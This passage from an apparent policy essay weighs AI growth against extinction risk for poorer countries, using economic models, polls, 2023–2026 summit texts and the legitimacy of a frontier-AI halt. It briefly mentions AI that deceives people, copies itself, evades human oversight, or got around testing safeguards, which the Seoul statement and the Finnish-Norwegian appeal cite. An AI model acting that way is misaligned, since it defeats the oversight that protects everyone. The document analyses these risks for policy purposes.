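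But that compares AI with doing nothing. Suppose that vaccines, clean water and ordinary hospitals could raise life expectancy from 60 to 75 with no risk of extinction. AI would then add only five more years, bringing it to 80, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 6% (1 − 75/80). A country whose people die of diseases that doctors can already cure has a stronger case for expanding ordinary health care than for taking risks with frontier AI.

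### Why richer societies buy more safety

In Jones's model, nobody can pay to make the AI safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) lets a society give up some consumption for safety, and finds that a richer society is willing to give up more. An abstract of the same work gives two reasons: each dollar of consumption matters less to rich people, and the future they stand to lose is worth more.

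With γ at 1, the formula implies that people who consume as much as Americans do would permanently give up 5.8% of their consumption, or about $2,300 a year each, to remove a 1% chance of extinction. People who consume a tenth as much would give up a smaller share, 3.6%, or about $145 a year.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk of catastrophe may first rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. If so, faster growth would raise the risk for a while but lower it in the long run. This argument is about speeding up technology in general, so it doesn't support speeding up AI alone.

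In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models that assume a society faces no risk if it stops growing. If a dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops growing still faces that danger, but without the wealth or inventions that might have reduced it. Some growth can therefore lower the total risk.

Critics of Aschenbrenner's early work replied that wealth may not be what matters. One argued in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion, that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however much they consume. This is a serious problem for the theory in the case of frontier AI, because the United States is among the richest countries in the world and its companies are racing each other and their Chinese rivals. Growth in Malawi might make Malawians more willing to pay for safety, but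 it would give them no say over what those companies build.

### An illustration: the same gamble at two incomes

Suppose a one-off gamble either multiplies a country's consumption by G or kills everyone in it. Let c be current consumption and u(c) the well-being it brings, with death counted as 0. The country should accept the gamble if the expected well-being from it is at least u(c). The highest acceptable risk of death is then [u(Gc) − u(c)] / u(Gc), the gain in well-being from winning divided by the well-being after winning.

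Suppose consumption, c, is 1 in a rich country and 0.1 in a poor one, and well-being, u, is 6 + ln c (the formula with γ = 1). Doubling consumption raises well-being in the rich country from 6 to 6.69, so it should accept a risk of up to 0.69 ÷ 6.69, or 10.4%. In the poor country, well-being rises from 3.70 to 4.39, and the limit is 15.8%. The table also includes a formula with more curvature (γ = 1.5), in which a year of life in the rich country is still worth six years' consumption.

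| Country and gain | Highest risk if u = 6 + ln c | Highest risk if u = 8 − 2/√c |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, consumption doubles | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Poor, consumption doubles | 15.8% | 52.5% |
| Poor, consumption rises by 20% | 4.7% | 24.8% |
| Poor, no gain | 0% | 0% |

Under the first formula, a poor country that gains only 20% should accept less than half the risk that the rich country accepts for a doubling. It would need to gain about 53% to accept the same risk. Under the second formula, a gain of about 5% would be enough, so the curvature matters as much here as it did for Jones.

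There are good reasons to prefer the first formula. The second implies that a year of life in the poor country is worth only about half a year's consumption. That is too low, because someone who dies loses all of their consumption along with everything else. Jones makes this point, crediting the economist Sherwin Rosen. The first formula also fits better with research outside the United States, which finds that the value of a statistical life falls roughly in line with income. Under Jones's formula with γ at 2, life on less than about $5,700 a year would be worse than death, which is absurd. Jones fitted these formulas to American figures, and they become unreliable when applied to much poorer people.

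The bottom row of the table doesn't depend on the formula. A country in greater need should accept more risk only if it receives the gains. Malawi would not escape a catastrophe, but it would benefit from AI only if its people had cheap data, electricity and a chatbot that could handle Chichewa. If AI instead took away a poor country's export work and left it poorer, the highest acceptable risk would be negative, so the country should turn down AI even if it carried no risk of catastrophe.

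### Objections to the models

With the first formula, a doubling adds the same well-being in both countries. The poor country accepts a risk of 15.8%, compared with 10.4% in the rich country, only because the formula sets the value of a life by income, at 3.7 in the poor country and 6 in the rich one. Anyone who thinks all lives should count equally, and enters 6 for both, gets 10.4% for both.

The lower figure is defensible as a description of what a poor person might choose for herself, but it does not justify letting someone else make that choice for her. Similarly, poor people's low spending on safety did not justify moving polluting industries to their countries.

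A planner who adds up everyone's well-being can accept a risk that the poor would refuse. Suppose the world has four poor people for every rich one, and AI would double the consumption of the rich and raise that of the poor by 20%. With the first formula, the planner would accept a risk of up to 6.4%, while the poor would accept only 4.7%. At a risk of 6%, the planner would go ahead even though the poor, who make up four-fifths of humanity, should refuse. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, an essay on the model, calls it "a big if" whether society can make a collective decision about AI at all.

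The models also treat extinction as a large number of separate deaths, so they count a 10% chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges this, and that many people feel the two are different. If 10% of people died, there would still be countries, languages and children. If that difference matters, the acceptable risks in all these tables are too high.

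The illustration leaves out people not yet born, and Jones's main results give them limited weight. When Jones gives them more weight, with γ at 2 and a jump to unlimited consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the weight on the future keeps growing. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

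That last result shouldn't make anyone comfortable with a 91% risk, because it assumes that the choice is now or never. Researchers might find a safer way to the same medicine a few decades later. Jones says it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. The essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* adds this option to the model and, after a correction to its calculations in August 2025, now finds that a pause is best in some cases. Waiting would harm people who are poor or ill today, and they may well put less weight on future generations than a planner would.

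### What people say about extinction and loss of control

No cross-national poll on extinction, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or a pause in AI development appears to include a low-income country. The World Risk Polls included such countries, but their only question about AI's effects was whether it would mostly help or mostly harm. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, listed 13 questions about concern over extinction or catastrophe, covering just ten countries. It is therefore unknown whether people in Malawi would take the gamble that is best for them according to the models.

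In June 2026, Public First published the broadest recent poll to touch on the subject. It surveyed more than 18,000 people in eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). Just over a third of respondents put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control", according to GZERO Media.

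Press reports on the poll rank countries only by general optimism about AI, and those rankings don't show how common that fear is in each country. Americans were among the least optimistic, but their leading worries were misinformation, deepfakes and job loss (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Politico). Nigerians could be hopeful about AI's effect on society and still fear losing control of it.

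Country figures exist for nine places, eight of them rich. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses an Ipsos online survey of 1,000 people in each place to study support for military AI. The survey also included several statements about AI in general, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for three of those statements.

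| Place | Unchecked AI could pose existential threats to humanity | We risk losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions | AI will help humanity address existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 | 4.12 |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 5.34 | 4.24 |
| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 | 4.44 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 | 4.13 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 | 4.73 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 | 5.03 |
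| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 | 4.15 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 | 5.14 |
| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 | 4.50 |

China is the only one of the nine countries surveyed that is not rich. Its respondents were the least worried about losing control of AI. They were also the only ones who agreed more strongly that AI would help humanity against existential threats than that it could pose one, but their average agreement that it could pose one was still well above the scale's midpoint of 4.

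Translation may account for part of the ranking in the first column. The German questionnaire used "will" instead of the English "could" in the statement about unchecked AI being an existential threat. The Italian, Chinese and Taiwanese versions referred to threats to human survival, which may sound starker. Those four places have the four lowest averages. The statement is also easy to agree with, since someone can think unchecked AI "could" be a threat while considering the chance tiny.

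Poll results on AI risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 about a potential threat to human survival. In another pollster's survey of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, between 9% and 16% included AI, and between 53% and 65% included nuclear war (*English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*). An apparent gap between richer and poorer countries could therefore come from differences in wording if their polls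 asked different questions.

Trust in today's AI is a poor substitute for asking people how they weigh growth against the risk of catastrophe. In an Ipsos survey described in Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. Worldwide, 51% were confident in AI that does a single task, such as translation, but fewer were confident when the question mentioned "super intelligence".

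An experiment from December 2025 comes closest to testing the trade-off itself. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one swayed people's choices.

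On average, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. That order fits the models fairly well, since the three richest countries cared most about safety, but people in Brazil, South Africa and India still preferred safety to innovation. People in those three countries also preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

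Within countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. This goes against the models, because if need made people readier to gamble, those with good incomes and secure jobs should have cared most about safety. Better-off people may expect a larger share of the gains from innovation, in which case the result is what the illustration would predict at any income. However, the proposals did not mention extinction, and people may weigh a risk to everyone differently from the risks of AI in an office or a police station.

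## What governments of poorer countries have asked for in AI talks, 2023 to 2026

In AI talks since 2023, governments of poorer countries have mostly asked for computing power, training, money and a say in the rules. Few have asked anyone to slow down frontier AI, although people in Brazil, India and South Africa preferred safety to innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Between 2023 and early 2026, the focus of the main summits moved from catastrophic risk toward access and development, which many of these governments wanted. In the autumn of 2026, European leaders raised safety again.

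### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments agreed on a joint text at each of four international summits.

| Summit | Governments behind the text | Low-income countries among them | Wording on the gravest risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Rwanda | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Rwanda | "severe risks", including AI that evades human oversight |
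| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Rwanda | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | At least three: Gambia, Mozambique and Rwanda | None |

India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda joined all four. Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines also went to Bletchley Park, where the British government had made frontier AI the main subject. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also welcomed policies that "could help" developing countries build their AI capacity, but promised no money or computing power.

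Ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul, according to the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website (2024). All ten are high-income. Poorer countries took part the next day, when ministers agreed on the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps someone make biological weapons and one that deceives people or copies itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

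The Seoul ministers also agreed that AI's benefits "should be shared equitably". *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024) quotes the Philippine technology secretary, Ivan John Uy, as calling it crucial to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity". Ministers from India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed a fairly detailed text on loss of control, so poorer governments have sometimes treated the subject as their own concern.

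The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also published, contains no such thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". Their list of priorities began with making AI accessible, and they announced a public-interest platform to support projects in areas such as data, computing power and training. The African Union Commission, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa signed the statement, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not.

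India then hosted the series' first summit in the Global South. The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) has a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", in which governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also took note of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and principles for retraining workers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The voluntary terms probably helped both China and the United States to endorse the text, but poorer countries can't hold anyone to them.

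Frontier developers made more definite commitments at New Delhi, agreeing to share data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of their models in different languages.

Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, writing for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, welcomed the New Delhi summit for putting those countries' concerns at the core of its discussions. They argued that earlier high-level events had helped sideline many developing countries' priorities. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) similarly credited India with having "widened the lens" beyond frontier risk.

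Others at New Delhi wanted more attention to extreme risks. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called for a slowdown until scientists broadly agree that more advanced AI is safe. He thought that the United States was conflicted because it relies on AI for competitive power, and that the rest of the world did not fully understand the danger.

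### The United Nations

Poorer countries have more influence at the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote. In March 2024 the Assembly linked AI rules to sustainable development. In July 2024 it adopted resolution 78/311, which China had promoted, on international cooperation to build AI capacity. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

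None of this binds governments. Cai and Guan write that countries of the Global South have the most say in bodies whose decisions are least binding, and the least influence over technical standards and export controls, which matter more in practice.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The UN General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned about catastrophic risk.

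Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and China. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and made four requests:

- permanent programmes to build up institutions, universities and regulators, with transfers of technology
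- voluntary funding to pay for them
- a Dialogue that helps to arrange practical projects as well as discussion
- better coordination among UN bodies

The group also supported human oversight, transparency and safeguards against bias, but said countries would need help to put them into practice. It did not mention catastrophic risk, though the UN's news service had asked before the meeting whether AI could benefit everyone without "catastrophic harm" (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026).

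In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), South Centre warned that developing countries could become dependent on foreign AI trained on their own national data.

So far these countries have received more recognition than resources. In New Delhi the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund, financed by voluntary contributions, for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. That is about 1% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. A fund of this kind was still a proposal seven months later, when the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo supported it.

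Even attending the talks is harder for poorer countries. The first two sessions of the Dialogue are in Geneva and New York, which are expensive to reach and often require visas, so Narayanan and Danish want the third to take place in the Global South. Cai and Guan think inclusion depends less on signatures than on whether a country can test models, supervise what its government buys, build its own datasets and get computing power.

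### The return of safety in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited capable AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

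Two days later the UN Security Council debated AI, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic present. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, chaired the debate and said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The foreign minister of DR Congo said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to write. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported both remarks.

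*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects other speeches from the same week. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said more bluntly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that countries could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health care, education and farming.

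Dar's worry is reasonable, because a safety rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow would also protect them from competitors. But a slowdown would first affect the companies that build frontier AI, and Pakistan has none. Pakistanis would wait longer for new models but could keep using existing ones. They would lose more if the rules also restricted chips or publicly downloadable models.

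Later texts combined safety with access. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, governments committed to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. The Finnish ministry, quoted in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), said the summit's main message was that AI should be well governed and its benefits more evenly shared. A Finnish minister said the summit had also heeded the September appeal. Barbados is a high-income country, but it is a small island state with no frontier AI company and little power to protect itself from other countries' mistakes.

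### Differences among poorer countries

Cai and Guan sort Global South countries into four types by what their governments can do about AI and what they want from it.

| Type | Main examples | Priority | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | AI for education, health and farming | DR Congo fears that the digital divide will become an "intelligence divide" |
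| Rule-balancing | Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Safety rules that stay flexible | Malaysia set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | National control over technology and rules | India defends each nation's right to develop its own models |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | A voice through the UN and regional bodies | Barbados wants rules that every state has had a chance to shape |

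These priorities can conflict. India and Brazil want influence over global standards and room for their own industries, while the least equipped countries need electricity, internet connections and finance. Cai and Guan therefore expect loose cooperation on particular problems, such as the price of computing power, rather than a united bloc. The African Union, for instance, tied its AI strategy to its long-term development plan. Brazil used its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to promote rules that favor development.

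Governments of the same type also disagree. Nigeria attacked excessive fear of AI, while South Africa spoke mainly about Africa's right to help write the rules. South Africa and DR Congo both linked AI to their minerals, such as cobalt. These minerals could give them some bargaining power that Bangladesh and Barbados lack. Argentina, an upper-middle-income country, opposed any regulation of AI in advance.

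According to Cai and Guan, the most pressing AI priorities for many poorer countries are early warnings for farmers, public health, access to education and digital identity, rather than catastrophic risk. They work at a Chinese university, and their emphasis suits China's government, which has promoted the development agenda. But the Group of 77's own requests support their judgement.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

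Some researchers from poorer countries have argued that their governments should pay more attention to catastrophic risk. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan, who work with the Kenyan research group ILINA Program, listed four ways countries of the Global South could affect whether AI causes a catastrophe.

First, a country's law matters if a company trains a dangerous model there, on a supercomputer or in a rented data centre. This is plausible for India and Singapore but much less so for most African countries, which have few data centres.

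Governments could also regulate some of the labour behind AI. Developers often train models with ratings from people who compare the models' answers, and some of these raters work in the Global South. However, a country that set strict rules alone would probably lose the work to its neighbours, so several governments would have to act together.

A local developer might also create the danger by retraining a freely available model into something riskier. This argument has grown stronger since 2023 because companies such as DeepSeek now offer capable models for anyone to download and adapt. Cai and Guan point out that adapting them still takes chips and skilled staff.

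Poorer countries can shape treaties, partly through how they frame a problem. Abungu and colleagues cite as precedents the arguments that cutting carbon emissions would hold back growth and that public health matters more than patents. They ask what would happen if poorer countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development.

By 2026 the Group of 77 and Nigeria were saying something similar. But they mainly asked for access to AI, which does not require more powerful models. A nurse in Malawi would gain more from an existing model that works well in Chichewa than from a new one that can do a physicist's research. A government could demand access to AI and support limits on more powerful models without contradicting itself.

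The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a research network launched in New Delhi in February 2026, shows how differently people use the word "safety". Its members are institutions from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists its first five projects, none of which is about catastrophic risk: tests in more languages, a classification of harms related to gender, guidance for governments buying AI, better evaluation methods, and a study of AI in health care.

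The harms they do address can still be deadly. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said at the launch that when a pregnant woman says her waters have broken, the literal translation from a local language may be "thrown away water". A health adviser that misunderstood the phrase could fail to recognise an emergency.

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said that countries of the Global South had been shut out of talks on AI safety, and that Kenya was the only one of them in the international group of AI safety institutes. Singapore is also a member, and Abungu and colleagues count it as part of the Global South. Thigo wanted safety to cover bias, misinformation and environmental damage. Osama Manzar, who runs an Indian charity that helps people get online, argued that AI safety should mean "saving people from AI", much as road safety means protecting people from cars. Malaysia's minister,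 Gobind Singh Deo, named fraud, scams and deepfakes as immediate dangers.

Civil society groups took a similar position before the Geneva talks. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights and environmental limits.

These speakers argued about which AI risks should take priority, without denying that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their argument has some force, because a ministry with three people working on AI can hardly study bioweapons, loan decisions and deepfakes at once. Money that rich countries spend on testing for extreme risks may also do nothing for a patient whose symptoms an AI misunderstands.

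But some measures serve both aims. A safeguard against helping with biological weapons should work in Swahili as well as in English, so testing models in more languages could make everyone safer. A duty to report accidents could cover both medical errors and systems that escape their developers' control. The aims conflict over measures such as a pause in training new models, which would do little about fraud or mistranslation with the models people already use.

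### Governments compared with their publics

Shettima's optimism fits Nigerian opinion fairly well, since Nigerians had the most positive expectations of AI in Public First's June 2026 poll. Kenya's government joined the early safety talks. In 2021, Kenyans were among the people most likely to expect harm from AI, though there is no evidence that public opinion influenced the government.

The views of India's government and public differ more. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN that each nation had the right to shape its own AI "ecosystem", but Indians in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred international rules to national ones. They also slightly preferred safety to innovation, though they might answer differently if asked about frontier models.

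The New Delhi declaration's support for voluntary, industry-led measures also fits poorly with the survey of young Africans and South Asians, who overwhelmingly wanted governments rather than companies to set the rules. No recent survey allows such a comparison for DR Congo and most other low-income countries, so it is unclear whether their diplomats are right about what people at home want.

### Access to models that companies hold back

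In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access to find and repair flaws in their software. It is unclear whether any organisation in a poorer country received the model.

The same month, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) asked the panel to examine how access to frontier models is changing. Sangbu Kim, a vice-president of the World Bank, had already said in New Delhi that developing countries would need expertise from richer countries and AI companies to defend themselves against attacks that use AI.

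A poorer country gets some protection when others have early access to a restricted AI model. If an American company uses the model to repair a widely used program, a bank in Malawi is safer once it installs the update. But nobody will have used the model to check the payment software that the bank's own staff wrote, unless the bank or its government gets access too.

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Organisations left out in April therefore waited about two months for a more limited tool.

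## Terms on which a frontier AI agreement could be legitimate for poorer countries

Governments of poorer countries have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in its rules. An agreement to limit frontier AI could give them both, or it could be a deal between two powers that everyone else has to obey. One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China stop large-scale AI training, possibly for decades, and bring nearly all other countries into the agreement.

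### Who bears the risk

A country that sprayed DDT or planted GM cotton took most of the risk itself, along with the benefit. Some harm crossed borders, since DDT spreads widely and GM pollen drifts, but there was still a good case for letting each country decide, as the Rotterdam Convention and the Cartagena Protocol do through their consent procedures. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would also kill people in countries that neither chose the technology nor gained from it, and those countries could not protect themselves by refusing to import it.

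A poor country can therefore want AI services without consenting to the risks of frontier AI. A Malawian clinic that adopts a translation app accepts the app's mistakes, but it does not agree to let a company in California train a system that might escape human control. A net gain for the whole world does not amount to consent either, because a risk can be worth taking for the world in total even though the poor should refuse it, such as one above 4.7% in the earlier illustration.

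The same reasoning limits what rich countries may do. If Malawi's government has weighed the mistakes of an existing AI health adviser and wants it anyway, a more cautious government elsewhere has no authority to withhold it for Malawians' own good. That government has a much better case for withholding a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger crosses borders. If one model can do both, the provider can try to block the dangerous requests while still allowing health advice.

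### Three tests of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject state consent, the simplest test of legitimacy, under which an agreement is legitimate if governments accept it through the usual procedures of international law. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so lack the legitimacy to make an agreement legitimate, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Even a democracy's consent can be barely voluntary, as when a weak country joins the World Trade Organization because it would suffer badly outside it.

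MIRI's draft has the same problem, because countries that don't join could not own or run AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence. If Malawi signed, it might be only because it wanted chips.

It is also inconsistent to require states' consent for a halt to frontier AI development but not for the development itself. Malawi never consented to the race to build frontier AI, and its lack of consent is at least as strong an objection to continuing that race as to stopping it.

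A second test, the all-affected principle, concerns people instead of governments. It holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Fung and Gray take an example from a novel in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, which helps some people around the world and harms others.

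In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, so the effects can't determine who should vote. He concluded that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a vote, which means nearly everyone on nearly every question. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls this the only coherent reading of the all-affected principle, but argues that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of setting the boundaries between electorates. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a person must be actually, probably or only possibly affected to be included.

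These puzzles matter less for frontier AI than for most decisions. Extinction would affect everyone, so everyone has a claim to a say if possible effects count. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that the principle's defenders have not properly explained what is wrong with being affected. For instance, a shopkeeper suffers when a rival opens next door but has no right to vote on it. Exposing people to a risk of death without asking them is much more clearly wrong.

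The all-affected principle is less helpful for deciding how much say each party should have. One vote per country gives Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people as much influence as India's 1.4 billion. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* notes that people's shares of influence need not be equal if they depend on people's interests. Everyone has a life to lose, which supports an equal say over how much risk to run. People who lack doctors and teachers have more at stake in how an agreement distributes AI services, so they have a claim to more influence over that distribution.

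Buchanan and Keohane offer a third test of legitimacy, which is stricter than state consent but doesn't require a world democracy. The table applies it to MIRI's draft agreement, using MIRI's *Summary* (2026) as the source for what the articles say.

| Requirement | How the draft does |
|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democracies that respect rights | Weak at first, because the United States and China alone would govern it |
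| No persistent violation of basic human rights | Depends on practice: members could monitor researchers and, as a last resort, attack facilities |
| Benefits that no feasible alternative provides | Strong if the limits work, since no existing body can stop a dangerous training run |
| Conduct that matches stated aims | Doubtful: the preamble speaks of preserving access to AI's benefits, but the summary mentions no fund for it |
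| Openness to outside scrutiny and revision | Mixed: a review every three years, but secret test results and amendments only by the governing council |

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more requirements it meets and the more fully it meets them. They also allow exceptions when the alternative is bad enough. If a halt to frontier AI development prevented extinction, it would have a strong claim even if it met other requirements poorly. But a government that doubts the danger has no reason to grant the exception, so those building frontier AI would have to share their evidence of the danger.

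Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. Keeping the test results of frontier models secret raises the same problem. Some secrecy is justified, because details about a frontier model could help someone build one. A reasonable compromise would be to let trusted scientists from countries without frontier developers see the results and publish their conclusions.

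The draft's most serious fault is that the United States and China could agree to raise the limit at any time, removing a protection that every other country would be relying on.

### Acting first as a small club

Very few governments would have to act for a halt to begin. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), and most AI chips depend on one American designer, one Taiwanese manufacturer and one Dutch maker of machinery. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* sets out the arguments for small forums: fewer parties agree faster, most of the risk comes from a few countries, and good rules can spread later. The global minimum corporate tax, for example, began among rich and large economies and then won support from more than 130 countries.

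Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of their results, even if they are undemocratic and the bargaining behind them was unfair. This is a philosophical reason for accepting such a club.

Adan nevertheless wants poorer countries included from the start. AI capabilities spread as they get cheaper, and a single country that fails to stop someone from publishing a tool useful for making biological weapons could endanger all the others. Countries left out early may also refuse to join later. Adan cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which mostly rich countries negotiated and which made the rest mistrustful. These examples are weaker than they look, because France's withdrawal did much to end the first and the European Parliament rejected the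 second.

The argument about spreading capabilities is better. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) also suggests that the best reason to include more countries may be to make the rules effective, since bad actors can move to wherever the rules don't apply. Rules can also suit countries that adopt them later poorly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports concerns that poorer countries that copy European law may lack the means to enforce it.

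Most countries have so far been left out of major AI initiatives outside the UN. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 took part in none of seven such initiatives and seven took part in all of them, according to UN figures cited in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025). The conference is Chinese-led, and China gains from such complaints, but the figures come from the UN.

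The arguments for a club and for wider membership can be partly reconciled, because they apply to different kinds of rules. A club needs no outside permission to restrain its own members, since a country like Malawi has no right to have an American company train a larger model. But if the club also binds outsiders, for instance by denying them chips, it owes them a say. The United States and China could therefore halt their own training immediately, while their rules for other countries would expire after, say, two years unless a wider body had approved them.

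### Subsistence and luxury

Climate negotiators have faced a similar conflict between a global limit and urgent local needs. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that cutting greenhouse gases wherever it costs least would be efficient but unjust, because it ignores what the emissions are for. Subsistence emissions are those people need to survive or live decently, such as methane from a poor family's rice paddy, and luxury emissions are any beyond that. Many philosophers accept that producing subsistence emissions is permissible, and *Emissions sufficientarianism* defends a moral right to do so.

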